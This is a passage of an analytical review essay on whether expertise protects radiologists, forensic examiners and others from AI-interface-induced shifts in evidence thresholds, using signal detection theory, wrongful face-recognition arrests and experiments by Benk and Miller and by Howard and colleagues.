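# Does expertise protect against biases induced by AI interfaces? The evidence from comparing experts and novices

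## How an AI interface can shift a judgement, and how the shift is measured

Many professionals now make judgements with an AI system's output in front of them. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has outlined a suspicious region, or a police analyst compares a suspect's face with photographs that an algorithm has retrieved. Even a useful system can change how much evidence people want before they say "cancer" or "match", and it can do so without changing their overall accuracy. Psychologists, physicians and forensic scientists have all studied whether experience protects people from this effect, but they have used different methods and often defined experience differently.

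Such a judgement can contribute to a wrongful arrest, as it did in the case of Robert Williams. In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and the city's police later sent stills from the security video to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search. King (2023) reconstructs what followed in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. Williams's lawyers paid King for the report, so it is one side's account. An analyst chose one still, cropped it and searched a database of about 49 million images with two algorithms, which each returned 243 candidates. One algorithm ranked an expired driving-licence photo of Williams ninth. The other did not list Williams, and neither returned his current licence photo, which was also in the database. The analyst recorded that the image was poor and that the hairline, ears, eyebrows and chin were hidden or hard to see, but picked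 Williams as a possible match anyway. A supervisor approved the choice within four minutes. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020. He was not the man in the video, and the prosecutor's office dropped the case and apologised, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

The analyst's job was to check the software. Michigan State Police's *FR Frequently Asked Questions* leaves the decision to a trained examiner, "not the computer". The list may have led the analyst to accept a weak resemblance, or the two faces may simply look alike in a bad photograph. One case can't show which explanation is right, so researchers need many cases with known answers, and people who judge them with and without the system. They also need to run the same comparison on novices to learn whether experienced professionals resist this kind of influence better.

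### What the interface can do

A plain recommendation gives the user a reason to say "match" that does not come from the photographs, so the user needs less evidence from the photographs themselves. People seem to find such recommendations hard to ignore. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which participants leaned towards a fictitious algorithm's labels even though the researchers had told them to ignore them.

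Police face searches usually produce a ranked list instead. An expert statement on the site of NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, describes lists of up to a few hundred candidates, with the algorithm's best match on top and sometimes a confidence score beside each face. The order may lead an analyst to spend longer on the first few faces, or to choose the closest match when the right person is not in the database. Comparison is also harder because the algorithm searches for resemblance, so even a wrong candidate will look like the culprit, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). An analyst whose sense of "very similar" comes from ordinary pairs of strangers has the wrong standard for judging the closest faces out of 49 million.

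A score adds a degree of certainty, which can help. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave one group of Londoners the system's similarity score for each pair of faces and another group only its verdict. Both groups told matches from mismatches about equally well, but the group given only the verdict leaned further towards "match". Scores can also mislead. The Florida case that Reason reports, one of at least 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU has counted since 2019, began when software flagged a man 400 miles away as an "85 percent match". That figure was probably not a probability, although it reads like one. King explains that a similarity score does not correspond directly to statistical confidence, and that the threshold for a match varies between algorithms.

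Highlighting a region of a scan steers attention to it. A radiologist may accept weaker evidence of an abnormality inside the outline and search less carefully outside it, which would produce false alarms in the highlighted region and misses elsewhere. Explaining the AI's answer could expose a bad answer or make it more persuasive. Some systems therefore use a hypothesis-driven design, which helps the user weigh the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. A recommendation-driven design instead proposes an answer for the user to accept or reject. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two designs in an experiment on lay people.

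In principle, the timing of the advice also matters. A reader who records a judgement before seeing the advice has their own view to defend. If the advice is already on the screen, the reader makes no independent first judgement, and nobody can work out later what it would have been.

### Separating skill from threshold

Most of these effects concern how willing a person is to say "yes". Percent correct is a poor measure of this, and signal detection theory provides better ones. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, such as whether a listener could hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection.

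In a task with a yes-or-no answer, such as judging whether two photographs show the same person, a "yes" to a matching pair is a hit and a "no" is a miss. If the photographs show different people, a "yes" is a false alarm and a "no" is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of true cases (here, matching pairs) that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false cases (non-matching pairs) that get one.

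The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of apparent evidence in the mind of the person judging it. True cases produce more on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some strangers look alike and some photographs of one person do not. The person says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Performance then depends on two separate things: how far apart the two kinds of case lie for this person, which is sensitivity, and where the person has put the cut-off, which is the evidence threshold or criterion. The formulas are:

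d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell true cases from false ones. A c of 0 means the person does not lean toward either answer. A positive c means the person wants more evidence before saying "yes" (a conservative bias), and a negative c means they want less (a liberal bias).

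Suppose two readers judge the same 200 cases, 100 true and 100 false. Both have a d' of 1, but one has a threshold of +0.5 and the other −0.5.

| | Cautious reader (c = +0.5) | Ready reader (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50 | 84 |
| Misses | 50 | 16 |
| False alarms | 16 | 50 |
| Correct rejections | 84 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 134 (67%) | 134 (67%) |

Each reader makes 66 mistakes, but of different kinds. In cancer screening, the cautious reader would miss half the tumours. In a police unit, the ready reader would name an innocent person in half of the comparisons where the suspect is not the person sought. If an interface made the cautious reader judge like the ready one, a study that reported only accuracy would find no effect. Their accuracy is also equal only because half the cases are true. If one case in ten were true, the cautious reader would be right about 81% of the time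 and the ready reader about 53%, with no change in either's skill or threshold.

In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that these disagreements seemed mysterious until researchers found that radiologists disagreed partly because they used different thresholds.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), volunteers judged pairs of faces, some labelled "same person" and some "different people", while a control group saw no labels. Accuracy was 73%, 75% and 75% respectively, and sensitivity did not differ reliably. The threshold, c, was 0.05 with the "same" label, 0.27 with the "different" label and 0.16 with no label. Because the average of 0.05 and 0.27 is 0.16, pooling the labelled trials would have made the labels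 appear to have no effect. c therefore has to be calculated separately for each kind of advice. The margins of error for the two labels do not overlap, but the control group's overlaps both, so the evidence that the labels differ from each other is stronger than the evidence that either differs from unaided judgement.

Some papers leave out the minus sign in c, and some face-matching studies count a correctly spotted mismatch as the hit. Either choice swaps the labels "liberal" and "conservative". Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which rises when the threshold falls. The formulas also assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. To test this assumption, researchers need graded answers such as "probably the same" rather than yes-or-no answers.

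The measurement problem that matters most for experts arises when someone makes no false alarms, because z(F) is then minus infinity and c has no value. The usual correction replaces the rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of false cases. An examiner with no false alarms in 10 false cases then gets a rate of 0.05, and one with none in 100 gets 0.005. At equal hit rates, that difference alone moves c by 0.47, twice the gap between the two labels in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. Skilled examiners make few false alarms and researchers can seldom get them to complete hundreds of trials, so the examiners' thresholds are often the least certain numbers in a study.

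### When a shift is not a mistake

A user should need less evidence to decide "match" after a reliable system outputs "match", because that output is itself information. A shift in the threshold is therefore not always bias. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) credits Robinson and Sorkin (1985) with the idea that a person with an aid can do better by using one threshold when the aid outputs "yes" and another when it outputs "no".

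The theory also gives the best size for the shift. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is the natural logarithm of the odds against a match, divided by d'. Suppose that matches and mismatches are equally common, and that the system is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the user. After it says "match", the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a match, so a user with a d' of 1 should use a c of about −1.4. After "no match", c should be about +1.4. These are large shifts, and people usually make smaller ones, a pattern that researchers call "sluggish beta" after another measure of the threshold. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reviews an early experiment in which listeners tried to detect a sound with the help of a visual cue, and adjusted to the cue clearly less than they should have.

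A user with a d' of 2 should move only half as far as a user with a d' of 1, because the division by d' halves the result. Experts who move less than novices may therefore be giving the advice its proper weight rather than resisting a bias. A shift is an error only if it differs from the shift the advice warranted. Howard and colleagues showed each pair of faces with the "same" label to half of the volunteers and with the "different" label to the other half, so the labels carried no information and the right shift was zero, though the volunteers had no way of knowing that. Outside the laboratory, a system's accuracy on a given case is rarely known so exactly, and the clearest evidence of interface-induced bias comes from experiments that keep the system the same and change only the presentation.

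### Automation bias, anchoring and weight of advice

Much of the research on professionals measures automation bias rather than thresholds. Automation bias is a concept from aviation that the European Union's AI Act now mentions by name (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues and quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. Overall, they made 13.5% more omission than commission errors, although that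 difference was statistically significant in only one of the three task conditions.

Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information on whatever judgement comes after it, whether or not the information is any good. For numerical judgements researchers often measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is the distance they move from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the gap between the two. If a pathologist first puts the share of tumour cells in a sample at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 45%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people on average move about 30% of the way towards advice, while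 general practitioners in a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment moved about 54%. Moving roughly halfway is rational if the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and many researchers then replace such values with 0 or 1, which can hide part of the effect.

The same researchers asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system. They counted automation bias as the cases in which wrong advice led an expert to change a correct first judgement, and found a rate of about 7%.

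These measures are not interchangeable. Weight of advice measures how far someone moved towards the advice, regardless of whether the advice was right, so moving half-way towards a right answer and half-way towards a wrong one both score 0.5. Counts of commission errors can miss a change in threshold. If a radiologist becomes readier to say "cancer" on every scan once the software is installed, including scans on which the software marks nothing, their threshold has dropped. But the extra false alarms on those unmarked scans go against the software's output, so they don't count as commission errors.

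Counting overturned judgements can also mislead when the groups differ in skill, because only a person who was right to begin with can lose a correct answer. Suppose the system is wrong on 20 cases. Working alone, an expert gets 18 of them right and a novice 12. The advice then leads each to abandon a third of those correct answers, which is six for the expert and four for the novice. The expert looks more biased if reversals are measured as a share of all 20 cases, even though both reversed the same share of their correct first judgements.

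Signal detection measures can mean different things in different studies. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to how well human overseers detect a system's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where the person and the system disagreed at first, and counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. The resulting c measures willingness to defer to the machine, not how much evidence a person needs to say "match". Someone who defers to a very cautious system will be liberal by the first measure and conservative by the second.

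### Who counts as an expert, and what protection means

Studies define experts in four main ways: by certification or job title, by years of practice, by measured skill, and by what people report about their own knowledge. In face matching, people who count as experts by one definition often do not by another. Mueller and colleagues review studies in which passport officers and notaries did no better on average than untrained people. German passport officers did outperform novices, but those with longer service did worse, so initial training may explain their advantage better than practice does. Professional facial examiners reliably do very well, as do "super-recognisers", whom researchers select for exceptional ability with faces. In Mueller and colleagues' own experiment, participants' estimates of their accuracy correlated only weakly (0.34) with their real accuracy.

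A finding that "experts" resist or follow an AI system therefore depends on who was counted as an expert. Rosbach and colleagues studied trained pathologists and compared them by professional experience. Benk and Miller measured expertise by lay participants' prior knowledge, which predicted sensitivity but not the threshold. That result applies to people who know more about a puzzle, and it is unclear whether it also holds for certified examiners.

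"Protected" is also ambiguous. It can mean that experts working with the system are more accurate than novices working with it, that wrong advice misleads them less often, or that the advice moves their evidence threshold less. An expert may be protected in the first two senses but not the third. Suppose an expert has a d' of 2 and a novice has a d' of 1, both start at a neutral threshold, and a "match" label lowers both thresholds by 0.5. The expert's rate of false alarms, or matches to the wrong person, nearly doubles from 16% to 31%, and the novice's rises from 31% to 50%. With equal numbers of true and false cases, the expert is still right 81% of the time, against 67% for the novice, and says "match" less often when the label is wrong. But the label has moved the expert's threshold as far as the novice's.

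To show protection in the third sense, researchers need to test the interaction effect, that is, whether the change in experts differs from the change in novices, with enough experts to detect a difference. If a study finds a statistically significant shift among 200 novices but not among 20 experts, it hasn't shown that experts shift less, because a group of 20 may be too small to reveal a shift of the same size.

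## Theoretical reasons to expect experts to be protected, or not

Researchers disagree about whether an interface would move an expert's threshold less than a novice's. They have different views of how expertise works, and they do not always ask how far the threshold ought to move.

### What experts have that novices lack

Experts can weigh a system's output against better evidence of their own. A radiologist who can see that a shadow is a blood vessel has a reason to reject the software's outline, while a first-year student may have little to go on except the outline. Experts should also notice errors sooner, because they know what a plausible answer looks like. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) argues that novices lack the knowledge to judge whether the system's output is reasonable.

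Self-confidence may also protect experts. Rosbach and colleagues cite Lee and Moray (1992), who found that people who trusted a system more than their own judgement tended to go along with it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rated their confidence in their answer before seeing the AI's. Higher confidence was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58), even after controlling for whether the person and the AI were correct. This analysis was exploratory and measured confidence, not expertise, but it suggests that confidence can lead people to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites several studies in which experts discounted recommendations that were better than their own judgement.

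Experience reduces some other biases. *Expertise and bias* (Collins) describes an experiment in which people valued a bundle of ten baseball cards, or the same ten plus three inferior ones. Non-experts valued the smaller bundle more when shown only one, but preferred the larger when shown both. Professional card dealers did not reverse their preference. But the protection seems narrow. In another study Collins reports, medical experts given non-medical problems were swayed by money already spent, and so were students. Experience reading scans may therefore not help a radiologist judge when scan-reading software is wrong, a separate skill that few radiologists have had long to practise.

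### What the theory of technology dominance predicts

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why large professional firms had promoted expert systems as a way to share scarce knowledge, then all but abandoned them within about a decade. The theory concerns reliance, which means that users work a decision aid's output into their own judgement, and dominance. *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), an entry in TheorizeIt's online catalogue of theories, defines dominance as the aid, rather than the user, taking primary control of the decision.

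Papers on automation bias usually cite the theory for its claim about inexperienced users. It predicts that, among people with low to moderate experience, those with less will rely on the aid more. If the aid also contains expertise that the user lacks, the least expert users run the greatest risk of a poor decision.

The theory's claims about experienced users get less attention. Arnold and Sutton expected these users to rely on an aid selectively, when the task is complex, they know the aid well, and it works through the problem much as they would. A radiologist reading a difficult scan with familiar software could easily meet all three conditions. The theory also predicts that relying on the aid improves decisions when the user's expertise matches the aid's.

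Sutton and colleagues, two of whom originated the theory, review the evidence for it. In a study of insolvency professionals, an intelligent system increased decision bias in novices, while experts used its advice to reduce biases they already had. In another experiment, novices relied on an aid much more than experts did, but the experts still relied on it somewhat and showed no sign of looking up its explanations. Sutton and colleagues concede that most tests of the theory used experienced people who would not generally count as experts, so its predictions for real experts are less well supported than its predictions for novices.

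In their 2022 extension, Sutton and colleagues add that experts can lose this protection. They argue that experts who can let the system handle a case will do so more and more often, especially under time pressure, and their skills will fade. When one corporate finance department stopped using a tax planning system after a few years, the staff who had once done the work could no longer do it. Sutton and colleagues judged that these staff now had the knowledge of advanced novices. A study that defined expertise by job title or years of practice would still have classed them as experts.

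The theory does not directly address the evidence threshold, so a "poor decision" could come from a loss of sensitivity, a shifted threshold or both.

### Why skill may not steady the threshold

Sensitivity (d') and threshold (c) are separate quantities, so greater sensitivity need not make the threshold more stable. Years of reading X-rays should raise a radiologist's d', but they would not obviously keep c from shifting when the word "fracture" appears on the screen.

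This shows only that steadiness does not follow from skill. Experts might still be steadier for another reason, such as confidence. Benk and Miller conclude from their experiment that experts are "just as susceptible" as novices, because prior knowledge did not predict participants' thresholds. But this result does not show that an interface moves experts' thresholds as far as novices'. People with more and less prior knowledge could have the same average threshold across all conditions and still respond differently to a recommendation.

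Itiel Dror, a cognitive psychologist who studies forensic experts, argues in *Biased and Biasing* (2025) that experience can make bias worse. What people already know and expect guides what they look at and how they interpret it. In his account, experience strengthens this influence, because experts attend more selectively, group details into familiar patterns and start with firmer expectations. Much of this happens automatically, which makes experts fast but also makes the influence hard for them to notice. For instance, a pathologist may have learned from past cases that a child's death is more often a homicide when the caregiver was the mother's boyfriend than when it was a relative. The pathologist may then be readier to conclude "homicide" when the caregiver was the boyfriend, even if the medical findings are identical.

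Dror calls the belief that expertise protects people from bias the "expert immunity" fallacy. It is one of six fallacies in a 2020 article that Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* summarises for lawyers, along with the belief that technology removes bias. Anyone who relies on an experienced examiner to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and on the algorithm to keep the examiner objective, risks committing both. Dror, McCormack and Epstein note in *Cognitive Bias and Its Impact on Expert Witnesses and the Court* that courts mostly assume expert witnesses are impartial, which exposes courts to the expert immunity fallacy.

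The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how large the effect is or whether it is larger in experts. Much of Dror's evidence, including a well-known experiment on fingerprint examiners, concerns background information about a case rather than AI output. Some of the mechanisms would also reduce sensitivity more than they would shift the threshold. Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes miss a second, and *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* suggests a parallel with strong chess players, whose attention stays on a familiar solution. An abnormality already outlined by software might have the same effect as a first finding. The radiologist would then miss the second because they did not look properly, not because they required more evidence.

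Inattention also weakens the first argument for protection, since experts can use their better evidence only if they collect it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, reports that both experts and beginners monitor automation less carefully when they have several tasks to manage, and that simple practice does not fix this. For example, a busy radiologist who only glances at a scan because the software marked nothing will not read that scan much better than a novice would.

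### How far a rational person should move

Suppose an adviser is right on 70% of true cases and 70% of false ones. Given 100 of each, it will answer "yes" to 70 true cases and 30 false ones, so a "yes" raises the odds that a case is true from 1:1 to 7:3.

The user has to combine those odds with their own evidence. Place that evidence on a scale, x, with zero halfway between the average true case and the average false case. If the two kinds of case follow normal curves of equal width, evidence at point x multiplies the odds by e^(d'x). If the adviser's errors are independent of the user's and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the user should answer "yes" whenever the combined odds are better than even:

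(7/3) × e^(d'x) > 1, so x > −ln(7/3) / d'

The right-hand side is the earlier rule for the best threshold, which also appears in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 paper on diagnostic aids. It is about −0.85 for a user with a d' of 1 and −0.42 for one with a d' of 2. The shift is smaller for the more skilled user because each step along the scale is stronger evidence for someone who separates the two kinds of case well, so a smaller step offsets the adviser's odds of 7 to 3.

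| | Less skilled user (d' = 1) | More skilled user (d' = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold after "yes" | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Best threshold after "no" | +0.85 | +0.42 |
| False alarms on false cases, working alone | 31% | 16% |
| False alarms after a wrong "yes" | 64% | 28% |
| Correct answers, working alone | 69% | 84% |
| Correct answers with the adviser | 75% | 86% |

Both users behave perfectly here, yet each often accepts wrong advice. The less skilled one accepts a wrong "yes" 64% of the time, about twice their false-alarm rate when working alone, but is still better off overall because a "yes" is usually right. Researchers who looked only at the trials with wrong advice would conclude that both users had automation bias, and that the less skilled one had more of it. The expert's lower rate would come from having better evidence, not from any special resistance to the adviser.

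Equal shifts are also misleading, because they mean that experts gave the advice more weight than novices did. Suppose that after a "yes" both users lower their thresholds from 0 to −0.5. Multiplying the size of the shift by d' gives the logarithm of the odds that each user has credited to the advice. For the novice the result is 0.5, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, which would suit an adviser that is right 62% of the time. For the expert it is 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which would suit an adviser that is right 73% of the time. The adviser is actually right 70% of the time, so the novice has moved too little and the expert slightly too far.

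Because this adviser answers "yes" and "no" equally often, the two shifts cancel out for an unbiased user, whose threshold over all trials is 0. A steady drift towards "yes" in such a user would therefore need another explanation. But if a user starts out cautious, pooling the trials can itself produce an apparent drift. For example, a user with a d' of 1 might use a threshold of +1 because false accusations are especially harmful. The best thresholds for this user are about +0.15 after "yes" and +1.85 after "no", which are equally far from +1. Yet a single c calculated from all the trials is about +0.73, so the user seems to have become more liberal, although the two shifts were equal and both were justified. The pooled c falls because moving down from a threshold as strict as +1 adds many more "yes" answers than moving up by the same amount removes. For a user with a d' of 2 who also starts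 at +1, it falls only to about +0.92. Pooling can thus create both an apparent bias and an apparent difference between experts and novices.

The least realistic part of the calculation is the assumption that the expert's and the aid's errors are independent. If a face recognition algorithm and an examiner both rate the same two strangers as similar, the algorithm's "match" adds little to what the examiner has already seen, and the examiner should revise their judgment less than the formula suggests. The theory of technology dominance predicts that experienced users rely more on an aid that reasons as they do, even though such an aid is likely to share their mistakes and its agreement is therefore weaker evidence.

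People do not follow the formula closely. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked volunteers whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The volunteers gained far less from the aid than they could have, and their results came closest to the two least efficient of seven models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own. Bartlett and McCarley also note that finding a different threshold after the aid's "yes" than after its "no" does not prove that anyone adjusted a threshold, because someone who copied the aid on some trials and ignored it on the rest would produce the same pattern. In a later experiment, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) found that people's answers were best fitted by a model in which they made small adjustments on some trials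 and copied the aid on others.

If people sometimes copy the adviser's answer, an expert's threshold can appear to shift more than a novice's, even when both copy equally often. Suppose a novice with a d' of 1 and an expert with a d' of 2 each copy the adviser on one trial in five and otherwise judge alone with a neutral threshold. After the adviser answers "yes", the measured threshold is about −0.28 for the novice and −0.35 for the expert.

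Task difficulty also affects how well people use an aid. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested 127 people and found that they fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A task that is easy for an expert can be hard for a novice, so novices may waste more good advice. They would then shift toward the advice less than they should, and the gap between novices and experts would be narrower than the formula predicts.

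### What each account predicts for an experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, experts with a sensitivity (d') of 2 and novices with a d' of 1 judge the same cases, first alone and then with the adviser that is right 70% of the time. Both groups start with neutral thresholds and know how reliable the adviser is.

| Account | Experts' threshold shift compared with novices' |
|---|---|
| Rational weighting | Half as large |
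| Protection through self-confidence | Less than half as large, after right and wrong advice alike |
| Skill and threshold unrelated | About the same size |
| Dror's account of expertise | As large or larger, especially when the advice fits what experience has led the expert to expect |
| Theory of technology dominance | Smaller on simple cases; larger on complex ones if the expert knows the system and it reasons as they do |

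A smaller shift among experts would not by itself distinguish rational weighting from self-confidence, since both predict one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to multiply each group's shift by its d'. Equal products would mean that experts gave the advice the same weight as novices did. A clearly smaller product for experts would mean that they resisted the advice, which would make them somewhat less accurate with an adviser this useful.

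Researchers could avoid the calculation by using advice that contains no information and telling participants so. The rational shift would then be zero at every skill level. If self-confidence protects experts, their thresholds should barely shift while novices' thresholds do. If skill and threshold are unrelated, both groups' thresholds should shift by about the same amount.

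## Experiments on lay people: what interface design does to the evidence threshold

Much of the research that measures the evidence threshold directly has used members of the public, who are easier to recruit in large numbers than radiologists or forensic examiners. It makes sense to ask whether an interface shifts anyone's threshold, and by how much, before asking whether experts resist such a shift.

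### One adviser, five interfaces

Benk and Miller recruited 320 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the results of 290. Each participant saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. The sets included red herrings, words that suggested a theme that was not there. Participants did ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it.

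Benk and Miller prepared the AI's answers in advance with the language model GPT-4 and set them to be right 70% of the time. They randomly assigned participants to five groups, one of which worked alone as a control. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation. One of these saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group used a hypothesis-driven design that gave no recommendation.

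The baseline threshold was 1.16, which is very conservative. The table gives each group's difference from the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the interface had no effect.

| Interface | Difference in c from control | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 | .002 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | below .001 |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 | below .001 |
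| Hypothesis-driven | −0.09 | .137 |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed reliably between the groups. The shift was largest in the group that received an explanation, so the explanation did not protect people from it.

The evidence that the hypothesis-driven design did not change the threshold is weaker. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so the plausible range for the hypothesis-driven group is about −0.21 to +0.03. That range includes the −0.19 found with a plain recommendation, and Benk and Miller do not report a direct comparison of the two groups.

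Participants also took longer with the hypothesis-driven design, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 with a plain recommendation. The extra time may not be inevitable, since *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes an earlier test in which the two kinds of design took about the same time and the hypothesis-driven one reduced over-reliance on the AI.

Thresholds also fell between training and test in the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation, but not in the control or hypothesis-driven groups. Benk and Miller describe the recommendation as a "moving anchor" and suggest that it discouraged people from improving their own judgement. However, sensitivity rose in all five groups, and most with the hypothesis-driven design. The feedback during training may also have taught people that the AI was usually right, in which case relying on it more was reasonable.

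### Whether the shift was a bias

The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" moved participants from a very conservative threshold towards a neutral one. Someone with a d' of 1 and a threshold of 1.16 would find 25% of the real themes and accept 5% of the false ones. A shift of −0.34 would raise those figures to 37% and 9%. If half the puzzles contained the theme, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%. In a word puzzle, a false alarm isn't obviously worse than a miss, so this shift looks more like a small improvement than a bias.

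A forensic analyst might have good reason to keep a threshold of 1.16, because the same shift would nearly double the rate of false matches. Whether a lower threshold is a fault therefore depends on whether the original suited the task. The experiment cannot settle this because it did not specify how serious each type of error was.

The baseline of 1.16 is uncertain because it is the intercept of a statistical model, which may not equal the control group's average. If half of the ten puzzles in each phase contained the theme, a person who always answered "no" would have a c of 1.28 after the usual correction for zero rates, so an average of 1.16 would mean that people almost never said "yes". With so few puzzles, one extra "yes" lowers a person's c by roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so the effect of the recommendations is about one more "yes" per person in every ten puzzles.

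### How copying can look like a lower threshold

This shift could also have come from occasional copying, which Bartlett and McCarley warned can mimic a change in threshold. The following calculation is an illustration and does not use Benk and Miller's data.

Take a user with a d' of 1 and a threshold of 1.16, and an adviser that says "yes" to 70% of true cases and 30% of false ones. The user copies the adviser on one case in five:

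hit rate = 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 70% = 34%

false-alarm rate = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

The threshold calculated from these rates is about 0.85, although the user's threshold did not change. The adviser favors neither answer, so mixing its answers with those of a very cautious user makes the combined set less cautious. Copying one answer in nine would produce the shift of −0.19, and copying two in nine would produce a shift of −0.34.

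A user who weighed the advice perfectly would also end up at about 0.85. Three quite different kinds of behaviour can therefore give the same overall threshold:

| What the user does | c after the AI's "yes" | c after the AI's "no" | c over all cases | d' over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts weaker evidence on every case | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Copies one answer in five | 0.48 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
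| Weighs the advice perfectly | 0.31 | 2.01 | 0.85 | 1.30 |

Only the user in the top row has become readier to say "yes" whatever the AI recommends. Separate thresholds for the AI's "yes" and "no" answers would help distinguish the three users, but Benk and Miller report only overall thresholds. They found no reliable difference in sensitivity, which is some evidence against perfect weighting but very little against copying, because a drop in sensitivity from 1.00 to 0.89 would be very hard to detect with ten puzzles per phase.

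### The claim that experts are "just as susceptible"

Benk and Miller base this claim on the finding that lay participants' prior knowledge did not predict their threshold. But average thresholds do not measure how far a recommendation moves the threshold. Suppose that less knowledgeable people have a threshold of 1.3 without a recommendation and 0.9 with one, while more knowledgeable people stay at 1.1 in both conditions. Both groups average 1.1, so knowledge does not predict the threshold, even though the more knowledgeable group is completely protected from the recommendation's effect.

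Supporting the claim requires a test of the interaction between knowledge and interface, which Benk and Miller do not report. Such a test would also have had little power. With roughly 58 people in each group, if each group were split into more and less knowledgeable halves, the difference between the halves' shifts would have a standard error of about 0.12. If the more knowledgeable half had shifted by 0.10 and the less knowledgeable half by 0.28, the test would probably have missed the difference.

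The experiment therefore leaves the question about experts open. Benk and Miller call for studies of expert populations to test whether their results generalize.

### Labels on pairs of faces

Face matching is closer to what some professionals do, and the experiment by Howard and colleagues has a cleaner design. Each pair of faces appeared equally often with the uninformative labels "same" and "different", so differences between the faces can't explain a difference in responses between the labels.

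The volunteers were 376 people from the Maryland area taking part in a larger test of biometric equipment. They judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, using a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the faces showed different people to "absolutely certain" that they showed the same person. Howard and colleagues excluded 33 volunteers who made mistakes on two easy pairs of celebrities.

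With the "same" label, volunteers accepted 72% of the true matches and 25% of the false ones. With the "different" label, they accepted 66% and 17%. Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels might draw attention away from the faces, which should lower sensitivity, but Howard and colleagues found no reliable change. They also used the graded answers to calculate hits and false alarms at six cut-offs, from very strict to very permissive. The results with and without labels fell along the same curve, as expected if the labels changed people's willingness to say "same" but not their ability to compare faces.

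Some volunteers read that the labels came from a computer, and others read that they came from a person. More volunteers distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%), but the two kinds of label had almost exactly the same effect. A professional's general scepticism about AI may therefore offer little protection, although Howard and colleagues did not test whether the volunteers who distrusted a source were less influenced by its labels.

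Copying could explain these results too. Suppose that volunteers adopted the label on 7% of the pairs, which is less than one pair each, and otherwise answered as the control group did:

| | Observed, "same" label | With 7% copying, "same" label | Observed, "different" label | With 7% copying, "different" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 72% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| False alarms | 25% | 25% | 17% | 18% |
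| Threshold (c) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

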